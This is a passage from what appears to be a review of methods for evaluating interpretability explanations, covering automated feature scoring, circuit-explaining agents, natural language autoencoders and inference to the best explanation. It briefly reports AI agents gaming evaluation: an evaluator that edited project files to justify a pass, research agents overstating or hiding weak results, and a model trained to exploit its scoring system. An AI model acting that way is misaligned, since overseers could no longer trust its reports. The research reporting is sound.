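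Automated interpretation of a feature usually takes two steps. First, a language model reads passages on which the feature is strongly active and writes a label, such as "French words". Then a language model reads the label and some held-out passages, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²],

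where aₜ is the feature's activation on token t, pₜ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Only the activations come from the network, and both language models work only with text and recorded numbers. The test still provides some evidence because it compares predictions with real activations. If both models make the same mistake about a feature, their predictions will tend to be wrong and the score will fall.

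The test can't tell a correct label from one that describes something correlated with what the feature responds to. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers who introduced the method acknowledged this. Suppose a feature responds to accented letters. The label "French words" will score well if nearly all the accents in the test passages are in French. Including a Spanish passage with accents would expose the mistake. In a test described in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model uses the label to write five passages that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the researchers measure the network's activations on them. This can cover cases that the original passages miss, but here it helps only if the model writes a passage in Spanish.

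A good score may not depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests of 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. As in Heap and colleagues' study, language models judged whether marked tokens fitted each label. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8%, where guessing gives 50%. A rule that ignored the label and counted the marks reached 96.9%. Counting worked because the program that built the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive, but only 1.9 where it was active.

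That rule required the number of marks in the inactive passages as an input. A version that used only the visible marks still scored 90.2% on 500 other features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, so their scores may come from using the labels, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats every rule that doesn't use the label, and if the score with another feature's label does not. When Chen cut passages at random places to remove some of these clues, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations using the right labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones, so the right labels clearly carried some information.

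Scores also depend heavily on incidental choices. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random sample of passages, the model writing the labels and the wording of the labels. For correlation scores on a small Pythia model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%. On three of the four measures, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another at about the chance rate or below. Average scores were much more stable, so they can hide how unreliable the scores of individual features are.

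Some checks only compare an explanation with existing ones and never test it against the network. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) scores new labels both by how closely they match existing labels and by how well they predict activations. Some of the new labels predict activations better than the existing ones do, so a judge that only compared texts could mark an improvement as a mistake.

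### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay and colleagues gave a language model the harder job of working out what each component of a known circuit does. Their agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts for a task, and studies one component at a time. Its four tools show where a head attends, patch activations, list token positions, and apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token.

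In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes down several hypotheses and chooses more experiments, often using prompts it writes itself. After the last round, it describes the component's role. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

Haklay and colleagues compared its explanations with six published analyses.

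| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choosing an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
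| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The first row is Wang and colleagues' circuit without its backup heads. A second language model, GPT-5, chose the published description that best matched each of the agent's explanations. Haklay and colleagues calculated three measures of agreement.

| Measure | What it counts | Uses the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Component functionality accuracy | Components whose description the judge matches to the right published group | Yes |
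| Cluster functionality accuracy | Components in each of the agent's groups for which the group's description matches the right published one, averaged over groups | Yes |
| Component assignment accuracy | Components in the right group, after pairing the agent's groups with the published ones as favourably as possible | No |

The agent did fairly well, though it usually fell short of full agreement with the experts. A one-shot system, in which Claude wrote its description in a single pass from the results of a fixed set of experiments, also did fairly well. Choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage.

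Haklay and colleagues suggest that this comparison misses the agent's strengths because it does not reward testing a hypothesis on new prompts. The measures are also coarse. In the end-year task, one published group contains all the MLPs and the other all the heads, so separating MLPs from heads would give a perfect assignment score. The judge has to pick from a short list of descriptions, so an explanation can match one of them and still contain unsupported claims. For example, the agent described one of the name movers as a specialised mechanism for identifying the recipient in human social interactions. "Name mover" is probably still the closest option on the list, and choosing it would not test the claim about social interactions.

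### Memory, guesswork and doubtful answers

If an agent already knows a published analysis, reaching the same conclusions is poor evidence that it discovered them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the groups of heads, their roles and many of the correct heads. For example, it named all three published duplicate token heads, along with two that aren't in that group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's, so someone who read only the explanations could easily have missed the problem.

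A model may also guess an explanation correctly without testing it. Claude said it didn't recognise the box task, but it proposed a high-level algorithm close to the published one. Researchers have studied few circuits in this much detail, and the same roles recur across them, so "copies the answer to the end" is a good guess before any experiment.

To find out how much the experimental results mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly permuted results from the same experiments. Accuracy barely changed until the permuted results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. This suggests the systems relied at least partly on the results, but they may still have used memory when the results were clean. The agent was instructed to rely only on experimental results, and a model could do so when the evidence clearly contradicts its memory but still use memory to interpret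 ambiguous evidence.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text and found that the head gave the previous token its highest attention in only 42%. This casts doubt on the general label, though the head may behave more consistently on the original task. In the box task, several heads in the largest published group didn't behave as described either. An agent that reported these heads correctly could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answers.

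### Exchanging heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

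d(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

They then check whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups. If a head's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1, with higher being better. Across the five tasks they report, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

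This test does use the network, but it relies on strong assumptions. Two heads can do the same job but read and write information in different directions, so exchanging their weights would break both. Heads with little influence on the output can look interchangeable whatever they do, and other heads may compensate for an exchange. The test also takes the circuit as given and applies only to attention heads. Like a faithfulness score, it doesn't depend on the descriptions, so it can't detect swapped labels.

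The evidence that the test works is also partly circular. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groups, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. In the fifth, indirect object identification in Pythia-160M, the correlation was about 0.03. Agreement with the published groups supports the test only to the extent that those groups are right, and Haklay and colleagues had just questioned whether they are. They present the test as a proof of concept.

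### Checking the code as well as the report

Language models can also check whether research was done as described. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code and receives a project's code, data and written account. It uses a checklist to assess whether the claims fit the plan and the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings extend to new data or models.

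Bai and colleagues tried MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half answering open questions, and people wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility problem in 93% of the projects and at least one coherence problem in 80%.

In one replication of the indirect object circuit, the research agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) described a supposed validation that only checked whether a component was on a list. A reader of the final report would be unlikely to notice the last two problems.

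MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on 81–89% of checklist items, depending on the question. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 others. On reproducibility, agreement fell from 80.6% to 57.2% when the evaluator could read the code but not run it, and to 26.4% when it saw only the report. The restricted evaluators gave projects failing marks too readily, rather than accepting everything in the report. These results show that an evaluator needs to run the code to judge reproducibility well.

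The comparison with human experts is limited because the three experts were authors of the paper and only one examined each project. MechEvalAgent also ran three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which makes it more likely to report extra problems. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so most of the extra problems were probably real. But early versions sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and Tan said that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

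Running the code catches false reports, but not necessarily flawed methods. If a patch activates a dormant pathway, it will do so again when another agent repeats the experiment, so a reproducible result can still support the wrong explanation.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods skip features and circuits and train a language model to describe activations directly. Activation oracles, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces as general-purpose tools, answer a researcher's questions about another model's activations. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe them without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees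 only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. Their NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variance.

This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In one example, a passage gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gives "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The description could still indicate to a reconstructor that the passage is about someone's real name.

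The example comes from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), who measured how common such inventions are in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They had a separate language model split descriptions into claims and compare each with the source text. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their own NLAs.

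A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, because the model may be representing a guess about what comes next. Using only the description, a language model could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

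It is harder to tell whether a description reports what the activation contains or what the describing model had already learned. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect what the describing model had already learned. It recommends testing on facts that only the model under study has learned, for example because researchers trained it on them. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some existing benchmarks can be solved from the conversation transcript alone.

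Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planted a secret in a test model by training it to exploit flaws in the system that had scored its answers, which it had learned about from a fictional Oxford study. An auditing agent with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it may have started with the same information about the study. This hardly matters to an auditor checking whether the secret is anywhere in the model, but it matters a great deal to anyone claiming that a particular activation contained it. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activations do affect the explanations.

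The most convincing checks use evidence that the describer didn't supply. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In another experiment, they changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents throughout a description of a planned rhyme, then added the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended its line with the new rhyme. This shows that the edited text can influence the model, but not that every claim in the original description was true.

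### When author and judge share an error

Replacing a human judge with a language model does little harm when the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that wrote the labels. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. Then only about 5% of the accepted labels are wrong. But if the judge shares the misunderstanding behind half the wrong labels and accepts 90% of those, about 19% of the accepted labels are wrong. Asking the same judge again won't help, because it will tend to repeat the mistake.

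Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output, which is a good reason not to let a model grade its own labels by reading them. A judge from another company removes this bias, but not errors that both models learned from the same papers. Both Claude and GPT-5 had memorised parts of the indirect object circuit.

Comparing predictions with the network's activations exposes many shared errors, but not all. A label's author and its reader might both give the words a meaning that people don't, so the predictions would be accurate even though the label misled people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their order. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably didn't rely on a private code.

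Researchers can also measure how often a judge accepts wrong explanations, but the result depends on which wrong explanations they use. Labels shuffled between features are usually easy to reject. A harder and more relevant set would contain labels that a language model accepted but an experiment on the network later refuted.

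## Can inference to the best explanation justify an account of a network?

No single test of a circuit rules out every rival explanation. Scientists in other fields have the same problem with things they cannot observe directly, and they usually accept the hypothesis that would best explain all the evidence together. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation (IBE). It seems well suited to neural networks, where evidence is plentiful but the algorithm is hidden. Whether it works depends on what makes one explanation better than another, and on whether better explanations are more often true.

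### How the inference works

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave IBE its name in *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965), and Peter Lipton developed it in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991, revised in 2004). Put together, their accounts give five steps:

1. Gather the evidence that needs explaining.
2. List the hypotheses that would explain it if they were true.
3. Pick the one that would explain it best. Harman's standards include being simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and explaining more.
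4. Check that this hypothesis is a good explanation in its own right, and not just better than some poor rivals.
5. Conclude that it is probably true.

Lipton distinguished the "likeliest" explanation, which is the most probable, from the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were true. "Opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but explains almost nothing. If "best" meant likeliest, IBE would just be the rule that people should believe whatever is most probable. Lipton made the bolder claim that loveliness is a guide to likeliness.

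The name mover heads in GPT-2 small show how this inference applies to a circuit. One hypothesis is that these heads copy the name they attend to, and a rival is that they only seemed important because patching disturbed the network. Both would explain why patching the heads lowers the logit difference, but only the first explains why their weights raise the logit of whichever name they receive, and why more attention to a name goes with a larger contribution to its logit. The copying hypothesis is therefore the better explanation of the total evidence.

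Lipton also stressed that people usually want to explain a contrast. In Vienna in the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis asked why more mothers died of childbed fever in one maternity clinic than in another. Bad air over the city might explain the deaths but not the difference, because both clinics had the same air. Medical students came to the clinic with more deaths straight from dissecting corpses, and deaths there fell once they disinfected their hands. Similarly, the name movers' attention to "Mary" explains why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" rather than "John" after "gave a drink to", while whatever makes it predict a name at all does not.

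Inference to the best explanation seems to avoid circular reasoning because it requires neither a direct view of the mechanism nor a flawless test. If a circuit passes a test because the test shares a flaw with the search that found the circuit, that flaw is a competing explanation of the pass. Researchers can compare it with the explanation that the circuit is correct, but they need evidence that favors one over the other. The weights provide such evidence for the name movers, but researchers have none for the S-inhibition heads' effect on attention.

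### Would a network's success otherwise be a miracle?

The most famous use of IBE is to defend scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they mention, such as electrons, exist. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) traces the realists' main argument to J. J. C. Smart in the 1960s and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s. Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

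Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this no-miracles argument to neural networks:

1. Networks make accurate predictions about data they have not seen.
2. This would be a miracle if their representations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to things and laws in the world.
3. A straightforward reason for their success is preferable to a miracle.
4. So successful networks represent real things and contain roughly correct theories of their tasks.

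They define a network's ur-explanation as the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They then apply the argument again to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and interventions show that those activations are representations, it would be a miracle for such explanations to keep succeeding without matching the ur-explanation. So the researcher's explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

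The first premise can be disputed because philosophers distinguish predicting new facts from accommodating known ones. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that the premise is false because machine learning models almost never make novel predictions in the strict sense. If success on unusual inputs also counts, the paper holds that it is too much like accommodation to require a miracle. This is a serious problem for the claim that a network contains a theory of the world, but less serious for the claim that it has learned some structure. Networks can memorise randomised training data, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, but they then fail to generalise. Success on fresh data therefore needs an explanation, even if the data come from a familiar source.

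The second premise leaves out another possible explanation, that the network tracks correlations that happen to persist. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, see neural networks as a challenge to realism because they predict so well without any commitment about what exists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network may go straight from observations to predictions without representing the entities behind them. But it notes that language models trained on protein sequences acquire representations of the proteins' structure and function. Networks probably differ in this respect, so success alone cannot show whether a particular network represents such entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics.

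A successful theory can also be wrong. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that many past theories worked well although their central terms referred to nothing. For example, physicists once made accurate predictions about light with theories that described it as a wave in an "ether", which does not exist.

### What an explanation inherits from the network's success

If the argument about networks succeeds, it gives researchers a reason to think that there is something to find, but it doesn't favour one account of it over another. For example, GPT-2 small's accuracy at choosing names cannot support the hypothesis that the three heads copy names over a rival hypothesis that predicts the same accuracy.

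An explanation of a network can be correct even when the network models the world incorrectly. If a network uses an ether theory to predict how light behaves, the correct explanation of the network will mention the ether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't rule out two different accounts that explain the same success.

An explanation's support therefore has to come mostly from its own success, but it may succeed for reasons other than being true. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that current theories are successful because scientists have discarded the unsuccessful ones, much as natural selection leaves few mice that do not run from cats. Researchers select circuits in a similar way, keeping the ones that score well. Even on held-out examples, Sutter and colleagues' trained maps perfectly matched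 an algorithm to models that could not do the task, so an explanation can succeed by this measure without being true.

Realists reply that selection explains why the surviving theories passed old tests, but not why they go on to pass new ones. This is a good reply, but it limits the argument to tests that did not influence which explanation researchers chose, and that a flexible method could not pass with a wrong explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to statistical tests of circuits as one way to apply their argument, but concede that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak. A circuit with the wrong labels would also pass any test that only compares its performance with the model's.

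The philosopher Colin Howson raised another problem, which is that the no-miracles argument ignores base rates. Even if few false explanations pass a test, there may be so many false ones that most of those that pass are false. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann (2016), whose version Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend, answer by considering how often theories in a field succeed. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Let R be the share of all explanations that pass, and suppose that at most a share k of the false ones do. Then the share that is true is at least

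(R − k)/(1 − k).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all explanations pass. If at most 10% of false explanations pass, then at least 44% of all explanations are true, and at least 89% of those that pass are true. If up to 45% of false explanations pass, these minimums fall to 9% and 18%. The calculation requires an estimate of k and a count of the explanations that failed, which the published successes don't provide.

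### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's best-known objection to IBE, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), is that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Comparing hypotheses shows which is best, but not whether any of them is true.

Interpretability researchers have reason to worry about this, because an algorithm-first search can find only algorithms that somebody has proposed. The candidate explanations may also all describe the wrong kind of object. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read a task's variables from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that individually responded to those variables. Candidates that all assigned the variables to single neurons would have missed this. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and populations as a hypothesis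 in itself.

A more radical possibility is that no human could propose the true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that matter to a network's computation but that people cannot understand. They conjecture that few or none exist, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism. The weak version is that people can understand most of the important behaviour. They don't argue for the principle, but they say the field depends on it. If it is wrong, even a very careful comparison of explanations would tend to end with one that is clear to people but false.

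Lipton replied in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that the objection is inconsistent in claiming that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably but have no reason to think the truth is among them. Scientists use background theories to rank hypotheses, so their rankings are reliable only if those theories are mostly right. They chose those theories by ranking earlier sets of hypotheses, so some of those sets must have contained the truth. Lipton added that scientists can compare a hypothesis with its negation, one of which must be true.

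Stathis Psillos, another defender of realism, argued that scientists do not pick candidate theories at random, because background knowledge rules out most possibilities in advance. He also argued that the objection applies to van Fraassen's own view that scientists can reasonably accept a theory as correct about everything observable. Accepting that much also goes beyond the evidence, and every candidate theory might be wrong about observations that nobody has made yet.

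These replies work better for some claims about networks than for others. In a transformer, information about a name can reach the last token only through attention, so researchers who ask which heads carry it know that the answer is some set of heads, and they can list every set as a candidate. They have no comparable theory of which algorithms networks learn. Much of what they believe about those algorithms comes from patching and related methods, so Lipton's argument would work only if those methods were already reliable. Comparing a hypothesis with its negation doesn't help much either, because "This head does not copy names" covers countless alternatives, and it is unclear what results to expect if it is true.

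### Using the rule to defend the rule

The philosopher Richard Boyd defended inference to the best explanation (IBE) with a version of the no-miracles argument. He argued that scientific methods rely on theories that scientists accepted by IBE, and that the best explanation of the methods' success is that those theories are approximately true. He concluded that IBE tends to lead to the truth. Critics such as Arthur Fine objected that this argument uses IBE to defend IBE.

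Psillos accepted this circularity in *Scientific Realism* (1999) but denied that it is a fatal flaw. The argument uses IBE but does not include the reliability of IBE among its premises, so it is rule-circular rather than premise-circular. Like Alston, who defended similar arguments about perception, Psillos held that a person can gain a justified belief by using a reliable rule without first proving it reliable. Nobody can defend deduction without using deduction either. Lipton was more cautious and thought the force of a circular argument depends on its audience. It cannot persuade somebody who rejects IBE, but somebody who already accepts IBE may still learn something new from it.

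The same kind of argument can be used to defend a bad rule. Suppose some people always infer the worst explanation. Their rule has an awful record, and the worst explanation of that record is that the rule is reliable, so they conclude that it is. Psillos can reply that their rule justifies nothing because it is unreliable, but then his own defense of IBE depends on whether IBE is reliable.

For neural networks, the general debate about inference to the best explanation matters less than how often the explanation that researchers rank highest is right. The method's record in physics is weak evidence about that. Researchers can get better evidence by ranking explanations of networks that contain a planted mechanism and checking whether the top-ranked explanation matches it. Applying the result to ordinary networks still requires an inference, but not one that assumes the ranking is reliable.

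### Measuring what makes an explanation good

To rank explanations, researchers need to say what "best" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case where this mattered. Two research teams analysed how networks learn the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms, though both explanations seemed valid.

Their framework lists explanatory virtues, their term for properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish these from explanatory values, the properties that researchers prize in practice. They draw the virtues from Bayesian statistics and from three philosophers of science: Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and Carl Hempel. In the formulas below, E is an explanation, x is the data used to make it, xᵢ is a single observation, and B is background knowledge. 𝔼 is an average over data that might be observed if E were true.

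| Virtue | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Acc(E) = P(x ∣ E) | How probable E makes the data |
| Precision | Prec(E) = 𝔼[log P(x ∣ E)] | How narrow E's predictions are |
| Descriptiveness | Desc(E) = Σ log P(xᵢ ∣ E) | How well E fits each observation separately |
| Co-explanation | CoEx(E) = log Acc(E) − Desc(E) | How much better E fits the observations together |
| Unification | Unif(E) = 𝔼[log P(x ∣ E) − Σ log P(xᵢ ∣ E)] | How much co-explanation to expect in advance |
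| Fruitfulness | P(new data ∣ E) | How well E predicts data not used to make it |
| Description length | DL(E) = ∣E∣_B | How many bits it takes to state E, given B |
| Hard-to-varyness | hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E) | Fit minus complexity k, for instance description length |

A small example with invented numbers illustrates co-explanation. Suppose a head copies names in both English and French. Under one explanation, there is a 50% chance that the head has a single copying mechanism for both languages, and otherwise it copies in neither. Under another, the head has an independent 50% chance of copying in each language. Each observation has a probability of 0.5 under both explanations. But the pair has a probability of 0.5 under the first and only 0.25 under the second, so the first has a co-explanation of log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit and the second has none. The first is also riskier, because a head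 that copied in only one language would have refuted it.

The last virtue in the table, being hard to vary, comes from Deutsch, who compares two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, the world grows cold once a year because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits Hades. Anyone could substitute other gods and keep the same prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but changing the details of that explanation would spoil its predictions, including the reversal of the seasons in the southern hemisphere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of hv, so that no small edit improves the balance of fit and complexity. Substituting another goddess does not change hv, but deleting the gods shortens the myth without affecting its fit, which raises hv, so the myth is not at a local maximum.

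Whether a circuit's labels are hard to vary depends on the data they have to explain. If the data are only the circuit's outputs, swapping the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" doesn't change the fit. If the data also include tests of whether each head copies names, the swap makes the fit worse.

Some of these virtues overlap. Since log accuracy is the sum of descriptiveness and co-explanation, someone who gives an explanation credit for accuracy and again for co-explanation counts the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule needs only two quantities,

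P(E ∣ x) ∝ P(E ∣ B) × P(x ∣ E),

which are the prior probability and the accuracy. If each extra bit of complexity halves the prior, the logarithm (to base 2) of the right-hand side is hv(E) plus a constant. Choosing the explanation with the highest hv is then the same as choosing the most probable one. Van Fraassen argued that it is irrational to give an explanation a bonus for its virtues on top of what Bayes' rule allows. Lipton answered that no bonus is necessary, because judgements about explanation help people estimate the priors and likelihoods. On that view, simplicity is evidence of truth only if a prior that favours short explanations suits the networks under study.

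### Trading fit against length

Suppose a researcher checks, for each of 100 tokens, whether an attention head attends mainly to an earlier copy of that token. The numbers in this example are invented. Explanation A is that the head does this whenever there is an earlier copy. Explanation B makes exceptions for punctuation and for words inside quotation marks. A is right 90 times and B is right 97 times. A gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.90, and B gives each a probability of 0.97. Stating A takes 30 bits and stating B takes 70.

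The fit of A is 90 × log₂ 0.90 + 10 × log₂ 0.10 = −46.9 bits. The other fits are calculated the same way.

| | Fit, 100 tokens | hv, 100 tokens | Fit, 200 tokens | hv, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30 bits) | −46.9 | −76.9 | −93.8 | −123.8 |
| B (70 bits) | −19.4 | −89.4 | −38.9 | −108.9 |

With 100 tokens, A wins because B's better fit does not make up for its length. If each remains as accurate on 200 tokens, B wins. The winner changes at 146 tokens because the evidence accumulates while the lengths stay fixed. Interpretability researchers can usually generate as many prompts as they like, so length will seldom outweigh a real difference in fit. Length does decide between two explanations that fit every result equally well.

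The result also depends on the language. B's exceptions take 40 bits in the example, but they might take only 10 in a language with a short word for "punctuation or quoted text". B would then take 40 bits in total and would win with 100 tokens, by −59.4 to −76.9, even though the head and the data were the same.

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By a standard theorem, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This limits how much the choice of language can matter, but the limit can easily exceed the 40 bits that separate A from B, so the theorem doesn't settle comparisons between short explanations.

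### Ratings of four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their framework to rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. One of them, clustering, sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats the members of each group alike. Another, the compact proof, evaluates an explanation by using it to derive a formal guarantee about the network's performance.

| Method | Causal, step-by-step account | Falsifiable | Appeals to general laws | Other strengths and weaknesses |
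|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Good | Poor | Researchers can control its simplicity, but it is rarely accurate for complex models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderate | Good | Poor | One dictionary covers many activations, but explanations can be ad hoc |
| Circuits | Good | Good | Poor | Accurate, but researchers seldom connect circuits for related tasks |
| Compact proofs | Good | Good | Moderate | They reward accuracy and simplicity directly, but nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models |

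The criticism of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that some features help to reconstruct the activations but barely affect the model's output. Researchers can change these features freely without hurting the model's performance, which makes the explanation easy to vary. The criticism of circuits is that researchers usually explain each one separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more explanations built from parts that models use for many tasks, such as induction heads.

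These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, based on a written rubric. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs. The ratings cover what a method rewards, not how often its explanations are true. A method could score well on every row and still produce false explanations if the virtues are poor guides to truth.

### Truth or convenience?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler, who defends the virtues as signs of truth in science generally, but they do not test this claim on networks. One of their own examples raises a doubt about it. A complete record of every calculation that a network performs on an input is a true account, but they rate it as very complex, easy to vary and unfruitful. The record is useless to people because it lacks the virtues, but it is still true. A defender can reply that the virtues are for choosing between short descriptions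 of an algorithm, since nobody doubts the complete record. The defender would then have to show that the simpler of two such descriptions is more often the true one.

Lipton named two objections of this kind. "Hungerford's objection", after the novelist who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, is that loveliness depends on the audience. Description length also depends on the audience, because its formula measures length relative to background knowledge B, which differs between people. "Voltaire's objection" is that we have no reason to expect to live in the loveliest of all possible worlds.

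Voltaire's objection has a partial answer for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones, which would give researchers some reason to expect simple mechanisms. But what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Most people would add the numbers and take the remainder, but the network turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric identities. The false explanation, that the network adds and takes the remainder, is much shorter in English than the true one. A better measure of simplicity would count the operations that a network can easily perform.

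Other evidence about simplicity is also discouraging. In the tiny XOR networks, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit scored better than the 26-head one on both fit and length, but it did worse when they knocked out random sets of heads. This is only one case, but it matters because the knockouts tested something that the two scores had not measured.

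A related virtue, avoiding ad hoc additions, would have misled people about the same circuit. Schindler considers an added hypothesis ad hoc if it accounts for an awkward result but has no support from the original theory or background knowledge. The backup heads looked rather ad hoc when Wang and colleagues first added them, but later work found similar compensation in many models. Co-explanation can have the opposite effect and make a false account look good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite research on conspiracy theories, which often connect many unrelated facts.

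Changing the measure of simplicity can also change which explanation is judged best. SAE researchers usually measure simplicity by counting active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoided unwanted feature splitting, gave a principled way to choose dictionary size, and made the explanation unique. These are real advantages, but any strict tie-breaking rule can make an explanation unique, so they are not evidence that the network itself uses the chosen features.

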